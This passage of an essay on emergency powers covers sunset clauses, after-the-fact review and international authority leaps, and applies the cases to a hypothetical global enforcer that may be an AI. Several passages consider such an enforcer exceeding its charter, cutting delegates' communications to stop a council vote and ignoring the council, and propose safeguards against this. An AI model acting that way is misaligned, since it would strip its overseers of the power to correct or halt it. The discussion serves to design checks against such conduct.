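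Larger samples still give some reason to worry. *Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2021) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline during a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if the normal yearly risk were 4 per cent, it would rise to 7 per cent, and most emergencies would still end without lasting damage.

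It is also hard to tell how much of the increase is caused by declaring an emergency. Wars, riots and economic crises can damage a democracy and also lead to a declaration. Some leaders already plan to weaken their opponents and declare an emergency to make that easier, as Papen did in Prussia. Researchers can adjust for economic growth or past violence, but they can't easily adjust for a leader's intentions.

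Bjørnskov and Voigt address the question of design more directly in *Emergencies* (2022), which studies natural disasters. Leaders may create other kinds of emergencies themselves, but they can't easily stage an earthquake. The study found that disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries with weak institutions might also be more likely both to write such constitutions and to handle disasters badly, so the powers themselves may not be to blame. The study also found that human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

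## Do sunset clauses end emergency powers?

The Enabling Act had an expiry date, but Hitler's Reichstag renewed it whenever he asked. Legislators elsewhere have kept adding sunset clauses to emergency powers, and a few of those clauses have ended the powers they covered.

A sunset clause shifts the burden of finding a majority from the people who want to end a power to the people who want to renew it. Suppose an assembly of 100 members lets the police search homes without a warrant. A year later, 45 members want to keep the power, 45 want to end it, and ten would rather avoid the subject. Neither side has a majority, so the power lapses if it has a one-year sunset clause and continues if it has no end date.

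The burden of renewing emergency powers depends on the procedure. Passing a bill through two chambers is much harder than signing a notice.

What expires also matters. Suppose a council of states declares a smallpox emergency, which allows a global enforcer to close laboratories, and the enforcer closes one in Lyon. The council could put an end date on the declaration, on the power to close laboratories, or on the Lyon closure. If only the declaration expires, the power remains available for the next emergency. If only the power expires, the laboratory may stay shut because closing it was lawful at the time, just as Germany's longer working day stayed in force after the enabling act of December 1923 expired. If only the closure expires, the enforcer can immediately order another.

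### Ackerman's escalator

Most sunset clauses require the same majority at every renewal. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator", which would require a larger majority at each renewal. He proposed it for the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when he expected governments to want to detain suspects without the evidence that criminal law requires.

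Under his scheme, the president or prime minister could act alone only until the legislature had time to consider the matter, with a limit of one week if it was in session and two weeks if it wasn't. The emergency would then end unless a majority approved it for two or three months. The next two-month extension would require 60 per cent of the vote, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent.

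In an assembly of 100 where everyone votes, it would work like this:

| Stage | Votes needed | "No" votes that end the emergency | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | None | None | 1 week (2 if the assembly is not in session) |
| First vote | 51 | 50 | 2 or 3 months |
| Second vote | 60 | 41 | 2 months |
| Third vote | 70 | 31 | 2 months |
| Fourth and later votes | 80 | 21 | 2 months each |

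An emergency that lasted a year would have to survive six votes, the last three of them at 80 per cent.

Ackerman expected the scheme to change behaviour well before the final vote. Each renewal would force a public debate about whether the emergency was still necessary. A president who knew he would need 80 votes in the autumn would use his powers more gently in the spring. The governing party would find it harder to campaign as the nation's saviour, since the emergency would depend on the opposition's votes too. Legislators who cared about civil liberties could vote yes twice, while the public was frightened, and then vote no. In Ackerman's example, the emergency ends on a vote of 79 to 21, one short of the 80 needed to renew it.

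He designed all this for terrorism. Terrorists may kill a great many people, he argued, but they can't replace the government, so the larger risk is that panicking politicians will permanently destroy liberties. But a global enforcer might face threats that could end a civilisation. If an engineered virus were still spreading in the seventh month, 21 of 100 members could stop the response, or threaten to stop it to win a concession on something else.

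Ackerman thought that a legislature could reach the 80 per cent vote needed to renew emergency powers if devastating attacks continued. That is plausible in a national parliament, where everyone shares the danger, but less so in a world council, where the 21 per cent needed to block renewal might represent countries that the virus hadn't reached.

### The critics

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objected that Ackerman's account of the problem implies that his solution would fail. Ackerman thinks frightened politicians give executives too much power and don't take it back. But they would have to enact the escalator and then leave it alone after the next attack. If they are as weak as he says, they won't do either, and if they are strong enough to do both, it is unclear why they need an escalator.

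Ackerman had dealt with part of this two years earlier in *This Is Not a War* (2004), where he looked to a period of relative calm for passing the statute. He admitted that even then the president would fight it and civil libertarians might block it. People do sometimes bind themselves in calm moments against what they'll want in a panic. But he expected Americans to adopt the escalator as an ordinary statute, which 51 frightened members could repeal, including its 80 per cent rule. Vermeule's objection is weaker against an escalator in a constitution, or in a treaty that a simple majority of its members can't amend.

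South Africa has adopted something similar. Its 1996 constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The Assembly can do so for up to three months at a time, by a majority vote the first time and by 60 per cent after that. But when Covid arrived in 2020, the government declared a state of disaster under a different law, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote, and it lasted about two years. A strict sunset clause on one power gives a government a reason to look for another power with a looser clause.

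The law professors Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge disliked the whole idea of a separate set of rules for emergencies. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), they complained first that Ackerman's scheme was vague about which powers an emergency would confer. He sometimes seemed to mean only detention, and sometimes an open-ended list of measures.

Tribe and Gudridge also thought he would give up too much. Constitutional law is a large body of arguments about rights and their limits, many worked out under pressure, as in the US Supreme Court's domestic security cases during the Cold War. They saw no good reason to put these arguments aside just when people need them. They also worried that a country that treats an emergency as a period outside its normal law may forget what it did and learn nothing from it, whereas remembering that they once justified a great wrong can help people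 avoid the next one.

Ackerman conceded that his critics had found real problems, but replied that they relied too heavily on judges. Courts may protect a detainee, but they rarely stop a president from talking about "war" on something as vague as terrorism, and such talk makes it easier to start real wars without asking Congress. He wanted presidents to be able to declare something milder than war.

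This addresses the complaint about courts better than the complaint about amnesia. Even when an emergency ends on schedule, people may still have no account of what went wrong during it. A council that voted every two months on a global enforcer's powers would need to keep a public record of its reasons so that new delegates would know why earlier ones voted as they did.

### Renewal by notice

The United States has a sunset clause for national emergencies that works in almost exactly the opposite way from Ackerman's. Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that American presidents get most of their emergency powers from Congress, not the Constitution, so Congress can attach conditions. It did so in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act.

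When the US National Emergencies Act passed, four old emergencies were still in force, the earliest from the banking crisis of 1933. The act ended most of the powers based on them after two years and limited new emergencies to one year. But the president can renew an emergency without a vote by publishing a notice and sending it to Congress in the 90 days before the anniversary.

The act did let Congress end an emergency by simple majorities in both houses, without the president's signature. It also required each house to consider doing so every six months, a duty that Congress has mostly ignored. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court took away Congress's power to end emergencies without the president's signature. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the country, but the House of Representatives overruled them. The Court held that Congress can't override the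 executive by its own vote, because a decision with legal force has to go to the president to sign or veto. Congress amended the act in 1985 to comply. Since then, ending an emergency against the president's wishes has taken two-thirds of both houses.

Under Ackerman's escalator, 21 members of a 100-seat legislature could end an emergency in its seventh month, whereas in the US Senate, which also has 100 seats, 66 members could not end one if the president objected.

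In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress couldn't override him, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts. Congress did end the Covid emergency by resolution in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to let the emergency end a month later.

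The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, and roughly half are still in force. The Preamble puts the number at 48. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter responded to the hostage crisis in Tehran by freezing Iranian government property. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, according to Little (2025). The latest renewal, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), explains in one sentence that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements. It also notes that this emergency is separate from the one declared over Iran in 1995.

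Congress received that notice along with three others, on weapons proliferation, Nicaragua and Chinese securities. All four appear in the record of a day when the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds (Bureaucracy Times, *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook*, 2026). Two months earlier, the president had extended the emergency that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

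These numbers make the situation sound more dramatic than it is. Most of the emergencies on the list are declared to impose sanctions, which block the property of particular foreigners, and many would probably survive a vote if Congress held one. A better criticism is that the word "emergency" has lost its meaning. In 2014, for instance, President Obama ended the protections for Iraqi assets that a 2003 emergency order had created, but he left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it again in May 2026. The Brennan Center also notes that the 1995 Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the president was late to renew it, and he then renewed it despite the lapse.

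Declaring an emergency is even easier than renewing one. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and the start of 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review, and Trump declared that many in the first month of his second term. Justice Robert Jackson had warned in 1952 that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies," a line quoted in *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026).

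The one-year limit sometimes works. President Obama declared an emergency over H1N1 flu in October 2009, and it appears to have expired without anyone renewing it or formally ending it. Trump's 2020 emergency over critical minerals seems to have ended the same way. An emergency over Russian uranium also expired, in June 2013, but Obama had declared a new one a year earlier that protected the same property.

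Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges Congress to tighten these rules. He and fellow legal scholar Joshua Braver want short expiry periods, approval by Congress, and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Requiring approval would put the burden back on the president, but enacting that requirement would take the president's signature or a two-thirds vote, which is Vermeule's objection.

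### The Patriot Act

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act set end dates for specific powers instead of for a declaration of emergency. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended them twice, then made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006.

The other two kept their end dates. One let investigators follow a suspect from phone to phone under a single court order, and the other, section 215, let them demand business records. Congress extended both four times between December 2009 and May 2011, along with a 2004 law's power to watch suspected terrorists who belonged to no group.

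Each extension in principle gave Congress a chance to ask what the government was doing with section 215, but the answer was secret. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using the section to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which the public learned only when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in June 2013. In January 2014, a government privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the programme changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

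The next deadline, in June 2015, therefore went very differently from the earlier ones. The three powers lapsed for less than two days, and Congress restored them only in a law that banned bulk collection. In 2019 the NSA shut down the narrower phone records programme that had replaced bulk collection, after technical faults gave the agency records it had no right to hold. In March 2020 the House, the Senate and President Trump failed to agree on another extension. The powers lapsed, except for investigations already under way, and five years later Congress had still not restored them.

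Both chambers had passed versions of a renewal bill in 2020, so the powers lapsed more from deadlock than from a decision to end them. Without the end date, the same deadlock would have left them in force. But the lapse took more than 18 years, and by then the clause no longer covered most of the original 16.

### France after November 2015

On 13 November 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris, and the government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law. That law has a strong sunset clause, under which an emergency ends after 12 days unless parliament passes a law to extend it.

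The French parliament extended the state of emergency six times. The National Assembly passed the first extension by 551 votes to 6. On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande said the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and a week later parliament extended it by another six months.

French police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's warrant during the emergency. The government also used its emergency powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism. Before the Paris climate conference in late 2015, for example, the interior ministry put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest.

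Ackerman's escalator might not have ended this emergency any sooner. The Assembly voted for extensions by 212 to 31 in February 2016, 489 to 26 in July and 288 to 32 in December. All three majorities exceeded 80 per cent of votes cast, although a thinly attended vote in May was closer. Ackerman thought modern societies were too divided to sustain such majorities for long unless terrorists kept striking, and in France the attacks continued. The result also depends on whether absent members count. The 212 votes in February came from only 37 per cent of the Assembly's 577 members, and only the July vote, after the Nice attack, would have reached 80 per cent on that basis. If absence had counted as a "no", more deputies would surely have turned up, but the government would have had to persuade them to.

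The emergency ended on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had signed a law that put milder versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could still confine a suspect to a town, search homes, close places of worship and set up security zones, but only to prevent terrorism, and a judge now had to approve each search. These four powers had a sunset clause for the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

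Much of the power therefore outlasted the declaration. People in France were better off than under the emergency, since the government could no longer use these powers against climate activists. But they were still worse off than in October 2015, before the emergency, and the ordinary law no longer had an end date.

### What makes renewal more than a routine

These cases are too few to separate the causes properly, but they differ greatly in some ways, including who can renew the power. When the president who holds a power can extend it with a notice, it tends to last as long as presidents find it useful. The flu emergency lapsed because nobody in the White House needed it any more, so the sunset clause only ended a power that was already out of use.

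Requiring a vote lets legislators refuse to renew emergency powers, but doesn't make them likely to. Israel has been under a state of emergency since its creation in 1948. Parliament has to renew it at least once a year, but Ackerman notes that a simple majority can do so indefinitely. France held six renewal votes in two years, and all of them passed. The Patriot Act powers lapsed only when both chambers of Congress and the president had to agree on a text, so any of them could block renewal.

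New evidence seems to matter more than deadlines. Congress repeatedly extended section 215 while its use was secret, then reformed it at the first deadline after the leak. The time that had passed since 2001 also contributed, as did a federal appeals court's ruling weeks earlier that section 215 did not allow bulk collection. Still, legislators who learn nothing new between votes have little reason to change their minds, and the sentence in the Iran notice could have been written in almost any year since 1981.

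A global enforcer would often supply the evidence for renewing its own emergency powers, and most delegates to a council of states would be unable to check it, just as most members of Congress were unable to check the NSA in 2011. Ackerman proposes giving opposition parties control of the committees that oversee an emergency, because they have a motive to look for mistakes. The council could do something similar by giving the most sceptical countries the first look at the enforcer's data, along with inspectors to test it. Those countries might also have something to hide, so they shouldn't be the only ones to see the data.

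Finally, a power is easier to let lapse if the agency no longer uses it. The NSA had already shut down its phone records programme when section 215 lapsed, so it had less to lose. The French police were still using their new powers in 2017 and wanted to keep them. Things built with emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. President Biden ended the border emergency on his first day in office in 2021, but the sections of wall that Trump had paid for with emergency funds are still standing. Trump declared the emergency again on his first day back in 2025.

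A global enforcer that lost its permission to act would likewise keep its abilities unless someone removed its tools. The charter could require the enforcer to remove whatever it installed during an emergency, such as laboratory sensors, within perhaps 60 days, and require outside inspectors to confirm the removal. This would slow the next response, so states would have to decide for each tool whether the delay was worth it. They might reasonably keep the air samplers that detect a virus but remove the switches that let the enforcer lock laboratory doors.

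## Does review after the fact restrain those who act?

A sunset clause limits how long an enforcer can keep a power, but it does nothing for people the enforcer has already wronged. Suppose the enforcer closes the laboratory in Lyon, and it turns out the scientists there were making a flu vaccine. They would want someone to hear their complaint, reopen the laboratory and pay for the ruined work. They would also want whoever made the mistake to be more careful next time.

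Review after the fact can restrain power in two ways. It can deter people before they act, because they expect to answer for what they do, and it can correct an act afterwards by undoing it. Either can happen without the other. If a court reopens the laboratory but nobody faces consequences for closing it, the next closure may be just as careless. Jailing an operator for ordering a missile strike on the laboratory may make other operators more careful, but it doesn't restore the building.

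### What deterrence and correction need

Both need a record that the actor can't alter and a reviewer who is independent of the actor and willing to rule. Independent judges sometimes prefer not to rule. According to Ackerman, the US Supreme Court refused to hear any case that challenged the constitutionality of the Vietnam War.

Deterrence also needs a sanction that hurts the person who acted, and a weakness at any step between the act and the punishment can undermine it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the evidence survives, a 50 per cent chance that the reviewer then rules against the official, and a 25 per cent chance that anyone carries out the punishment. The official then has only a 10 per cent chance of being punished. A general who thinks he is saving his country may accept that risk.

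A deterrent can also be too strong. An operator who fears prison may hesitate while a real virus spreads. Knowing the outcome can mislead reviewers too. If the enforcer closes a laboratory and no epidemic follows, the closure may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. A fair reviewer would judge the enforcer by what it knew when it acted, which again requires an honest record.

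Review after the fact can correct an act only if the act can be reversed. Money can partly make up for irreversible harm, and Ackerman wants the government to pay innocent people it detains after a terrorist attack, just as it pays landowners when it builds a motorway across their fields. He would still limit each detention to 45 or 60 days, because the harm grows as people lose touch with their families and jobs. Slow review therefore usually lets the harm grow and makes it harder to correct.

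### Breaking the law openly

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross proposed an "extra-legal measures" model of emergency power, which relies on review after the fact. Under this model, officials may break the law in an extreme emergency if they think the public good requires it, but they must openly admit what they did and ask the public to ratify it. If the public refuses, they face lawsuits and perhaps criminal charges.

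Gross borrows an analogy from Thomas Jefferson, who compared such an official to a guardian who makes an unauthorised purchase for a child. When the child grows up and disowns the deal, the guardian has to "get out of the scrape" as best he can.

Ratification can take several forms. A legislature can pass a law protecting the officials from lawsuits, voters can re-elect them, prosecutors can decline to charge them, juries can acquit them, and a president can pardon them. None of this necessarily makes the act legal. In 1799, for example, an American naval captain, George Little, followed orders and seized a Danish ship that Congress had given the navy no power to seize. The Supreme Court made him pay damages to the ship's owners, and Congress later reimbursed him without changing the law that made the seizure illegal.

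Gross thinks this arrangement would help judges. A court that fears for the country's safety may weaken a right so that the government can act, and the right stays weaker for everyone after the crisis. Under his model the court can uphold the right in full, knowing officials can still break the law if the danger is serious enough.

Abraham Lincoln's message to Congress of 4 July 1861 is probably the best-known request for ratification. Congress was not in session when the Civil War began in April, and Lincoln summoned it to meet on 4 July, more than 11 weeks later. In the meantime he blockaded Southern ports and enlarged the army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. He also suspended habeas corpus, which let the army hold prisoners without bringing them before a judge. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend it, and the administration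 ignored the ruling.

Lincoln told Congress that he had taken the military measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that it would ratify them. He was less apologetic about suspending habeas corpus, asking whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted to save that one. But he also argued that the suspension was legal, because the Constitution allows it in a rebellion and doesn't specify who may order it, so he fits Gross's model only in part.

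In August 1861 Congress approved what Lincoln had done with the army and navy. It passed nothing on habeas corpus until March 1863, when it authorised the president to suspend the right and gave officials a defence against lawsuits over earlier arrests.

Congress reviewed Lincoln's acts, but under conditions that made refusal very unlikely. He had chosen the date of the session, and most Southern members had left. Congress approved the acts in a clause of a bill that raised soldiers' pay, which it passed about two weeks after the Union lost the Battle of Bull Run. By then, rejecting the new regiments would have meant sending an army home in the middle of a war. Ackerman does not think this kind of approval is enough, and wants legislators to keep voting for as long as the powers last.

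### Would open lawlessness spread?

Ackerman's main objection to Gross is that after a terrorist attack has frightened the public, officials who have made a virtue of breaking the law may stir up more panic and use it to set up a permanent regime of arbitrary rule. He writes, "Lawlessness, once publicly embraced, may escalate uncontrollably."

Gross had anticipated this a year earlier. He acknowledged that officials who get away with breaking the law may keep doing it, and that citizens may copy them. But he expected three things to hold officials back. Most officials feel uneasy about breaking a law that their country respects. They know they will have to explain themselves in public, and "it seemed necessary" may not be a good enough explanation. They also can't be sure of ratification, and the more important the right they violate, the less sure they should be. He thought this uncertainty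 would discourage rash acts without stopping officials from acting when the stakes are high enough.

The disagreement is largely about how a frightened public behaves. Gross expects citizens of an established democracy to be wary of officials who break the law in their name. Ackerman's scenario starts with those citizens already in a panic, so they would be lenient toward the officials who most need strict judgment. Much depends on when the public decides. A vote two years after the attack would probably be a better check than a vote two weeks after it, but anyone the officials had wrongly locked up would have to wait two years for that vote.

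American practice also weakens Gross's argument from uncertainty. People can sometimes sue federal officials personally for violating their constitutional rights, and Gross uses these suits as a model for deterrence. But he concedes that they seldom succeed, and that when they do, the government almost always pays for the official. He regards that payment as a form of ratification, but if it is nearly automatic, the official has little to be uncertain about. The Supreme Court has since made such suits even harder to bring.

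The model also depends on officials admitting what they did. Gross notes the objection that an official who may override the law in an emergency could also override the duty to admit it. The National Security Agency did not announce that it was collecting Americans' phone records, so for years the public could not ratify or reject the program.

An AI enforcer would fit the model badly. Its founders would have to build a system that breaks its own charter when it judges the danger great enough, which is close to the behaviour they would most want to prevent. An AI might also not feel the unease that restrains Gross's official. A safer version would leave the decision to human operators, who would sign any order for the enforcer to exceed its mandate and face trial if a council of states refused to ratify it. That would preserve the deterrent, but only for threats slow enough for a person to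 give the order.

### Three emergencies and how long review took

Three cases show how much the speed and remedy of review can vary. The US Supreme Court reviewed a president's emergency measures in two cases, and a parliament did so in the third.

| | Removal of Japanese Americans | Emergency tariffs | South Korean martial law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 1942 | February 2025 | 3 December 2024 |
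| Time to the ruling or vote | 34 months | About 12 months | About two and a half hours |
| Result | Upheld | Struck down | Voted down |
| Remedy | $20,000 per survivor, from 1990 | Refunds with interest, from May 2026 | End of martial law within about six hours |
| Sanction on the president | None | None | Removal from office and a life sentence |

### Korematsu

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people from military areas. The army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. About two-thirds of them were American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a welder from Oakland, refused to go, and a court convicted him.

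The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three in December 1944. On the same day, in a separate case, it ruled that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal. But the government had announced the day before that it would start letting people return to the coast, so the policy was already ending when the favourable ruling came.

Part of the problem was that the Supreme Court ruled on the government's claim of urgency without knowing that the general in charge had disagreed with it. The government defended the removals partly by saying it had no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones. General John DeWitt, who ran the operation, had originally written that time was not the issue, because he thought nobody could tell them apart. The War Department had the passage rewritten and burned copies of the original. A researcher, Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga,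 found a surviving copy in the National Archives about 40 years later, and in 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction because the government had misled the courts.

The rest of the correction was just as slow. President Gerald Ford formally rescinded Roosevelt's order in 1976, and Congress approved compensation in 1988. About 82,000 people eventually received $20,000 each, but many others had already died. In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Korematsu decision had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided", in an opinion upholding a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries.

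Ackerman describes a familiar cycle in which judges let the government do what it wants during a crisis, criticise it over the following decades, and become strict again until the next crisis. He thinks this may be tolerable if serious emergencies come once or twice in a lifetime. If they come every few years, the next one arrives while the bad precedent is still in force. A global enforcer would deal only with emergencies, so its judges would never have the quiet decades they need to become strict again.

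Gross could reply that under his model the Court would have ruled for Korematsu and left Roosevelt to ask for ratification. The ruling would have been better law, but the camps might have stayed open, because Congress would probably have ratified the removal orders. In March 1942 it had made disobeying them a crime, by voice vote and with almost no debate.

### The tariffs

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on imports from most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict trade and finance during a national emergency. He cited emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit.

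The encyclopedia article *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* recounts that two courts ruled against the tariffs that year but suspended their orders while the government appealed, so importers kept paying. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six to three that the act does not authorise any tariffs. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court distinguished the power to regulate imports, which the act gives the president, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives Congress. The Court didn't need to decide whether the emergencies were real.

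Refunding the tariffs has been slow, even though money is about the easiest thing to give back and customs officials had a record of who had paid. The majority gave no instructions about refunds, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in dissent that the process was likely to be a "mess", according to Pillsbury's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs*. The first payments went out around 11 May, and by the end of July the government had returned about $100 billion including interest, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds* (2026) puts the total owed at $166 billion.

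The default rule mattered here too, because importers had to file for a refund and those who didn't file got nothing. A trade judge ordered refunds for every company that had paid, but the government argued that he had exceeded his authority, according to ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). In November, lawyers for the importers were still asking a court to make the refunds automatic, according to Rogelberg's *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (2026). The refunds go to the businesses that paid the tariffs, and only some of the money is reaching consumers, according to CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs* (2026). Refunds also can't bring back the customers of a shop that closed because its supplies became too expensive.

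The ruling was much weaker as a deterrent. The refunds came from the Treasury, so no official paid anything personally. Within hours, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of a 1974 trade law, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The government has collected between $21.9 billion and $25.3 billion a month in customs duties since April, roughly three times the level before 2025 (Baranovsky 2026, *Charted*).

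The ruling came after the fact and didn't make the president regret using IEEPA, but it did limit which powers he could use next. IEEPA had seemed to let him set any tariff on any country for as long as he liked, whereas tariffs under Section 122 are capped at 15 per cent and expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

### South Korea's night of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea. The army then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and soldiers and police went to the Assembly building.

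South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it. By 1 a.m. 190 members had reached the chamber, some by climbing over the fence, and all of them voted to end it, including 18 from President Yoon's own party. Yoon agreed to lift martial law at about 4.30 a.m.

South Korea's National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol on 14 December 2024, at the second attempt, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

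Good rules helped the Assembly. It has a single chamber and needs only a simple majority, and a South Korean president, unlike a Weimar president, can't dissolve it to escape its vote. Opposition parties already held 192 seats. The facts were also easy to judge. Anyone in Seoul could see there was no invasion or uprising, so legislators didn't need secret intelligence to decide.

The rules would have been useless if the soldiers had reached the chamber first and emptied it. Officers controlling the airspace over central Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell them what the flight was for. When the troops arrived and broke in through the windows, Assembly staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers. Outside, crowds stood in front of army vehicles. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon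 had told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, which he did not do. Yoon denied giving the order.

The Constitutional Court said that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The vote also depended on legislators being nearby, and many were at home in Seoul, a taxi ride from the building. A declaration in August, with members away on holiday, might have ended differently.

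Deterrence had mixed results that night. South Korean courts had convicted an earlier ruler, General Chun Doo-hwan, in 1996 for seizing power. Yoon, a former chief prosecutor, must have known this, but it didn't stop him. The president at the time had pardoned Chun in 1997, which may have made the threat less frightening. The memory of those trials may have restrained the officers below Yoon more, since they could expect to face a court if they dragged legislators out of the chamber and the plan failed.

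### An enforcer with the decisive force

Justice Robert Jackson wrote in his Korematsu dissent, which Gross quotes with approval, that the main restraint on "those who command the physical forces of the country" must be the political judgment of their contemporaries and the moral judgment of history. A more immediate restraint protected South Korea's legislators, because Yoon commanded his forces only through other people, and enough of those people hesitated.

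An enforcer with automated weapons would have no airspace officers to ask what a flight was for, and it would lose very little time. The 40-minute delay mattered in Seoul because legislators needed about two and a half hours to gather and vote. Delegates to a world council would live in many countries and would probably have to vote remotely. An enforcer that wanted to prevent the vote could cut their connections before most of them knew anything had happened.

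The council could reduce this danger by keeping its communications entirely separate from the enforcer's systems and by letting any delegate call a vote. States could also keep control of something the enforcer needs, as the Seoul officers controlled the airspace. For instance, the enforcer's aircraft might need clearance from the country they were entering, though a government hiding a weapons programme would refuse.

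How much this matters depends on why the enforcer needs checking. If it has made an honest mistake and accepts the council's authority, it could reopen the Lyon laboratory seconds after the vote, much faster than Yoon backed down. If it has decided that the council is wrong and must be kept from interfering, the vote would change nothing unless someone else could still cut its power or ground its aircraft. Yoon was the second kind of actor. Prosecutors say that after the Assembly voted against him, he told a commander to carry on because he could declare martial law a second or third time.

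## What happened when emergency powers reached across the world?

Yoon's martial law applied only in South Korea, whereas a global enforcer's orders would apply in nearly 200 countries. International organisations have claimed several emergency powers on that scale since 2001, and in June 2026 one letter from the US government took two AI models offline worldwide.

### Authority leaps

International organisations are usually weak, because states disagree with one another and guard their sovereignty. In *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argues that a crisis can suddenly free them from these limits. He contrasts such "authority leaps" with mission creep, in which officials slowly stretch their mandate while governments aren't paying attention. In an authority leap, the organisation openly takes a power that its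 rules don't clearly give it and says the crisis makes this necessary. It escapes some of the usual checks by other bodies, overrides some rights of those who must obey it, or both.

His leading example is the European Central Bank. From 2010, when several eurozone governments were struggling to borrow, the bank became their lender of last resort, a role that the EU's treaties seemed to rule out. In return, it demanded austerity. The bank's president called this an "exceptional intervention", and most eurozone governments, including Germany's, privately supported it. Those who lost influence were mainly the governments and voters of the countries that needed the money. How far the bank broke its rules is debatable, since the EU's highest court later found its main bond-buying plan lawful.

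In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers* (E-International Relations), Kreuder-Sonnen summarises his book on the subject, which compares six cases, two each from the UN Security Council, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the EU. Some of the new powers became permanent, which he calls a ratchet. In other cases, resistance forced the organisation to limit its new powers, which he calls a rollback.

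He explains the difference by which side can persuade others that the powers are, or are not, in proportion to the danger. This is easier for defenders if the crisis still looks serious and there are clear signs that the measures work, and easier for opponents if the measures violate rights that almost everyone recognises. The wishes of powerful states don't fully explain the difference, because the United States and most of the other permanent members of the Security Council wanted to keep both of the powers the Council had taken after 2001, but kept one and had to accept limits on the other.

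### Lawmaking by the Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto a decision. Before 2001 it mostly dealt with particular conflicts, for example by imposing sanctions on a country that had invaded another. Seventeen days after the 11 September attacks, it ordered every state in the world to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' money. The order had no end date. States normally make general rules like these by treaty, which binds only the countries that join, and few had joined the existing treaty on terrorist financing.

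In 2004, the United States and others proposed a second resolution of the same kind, which would require all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. Some governments objected that the UN Charter did not let the Council's 15 members legislate for 191 countries. Supporters replied that such weapons in terrorists' hands were the greatest danger to mankind, and dismissed the objections as "legal niceties". The Council passed the resolution unanimously. In 2014, it used the same method to make states punish people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups.

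Kreuder-Sonnen thinks the opponents failed because terrorism still looked urgent in 2004 and because the new rules formally restricted only the sovereignty of states, which wins less sympathy than a person's right to a hearing. In practice the rules also affected individuals, because the 2001 resolution did not define terrorism and each government could write a law with a definition that included its own opponents. But someone imprisoned under such a law would blame the government that passed it, not the Council.

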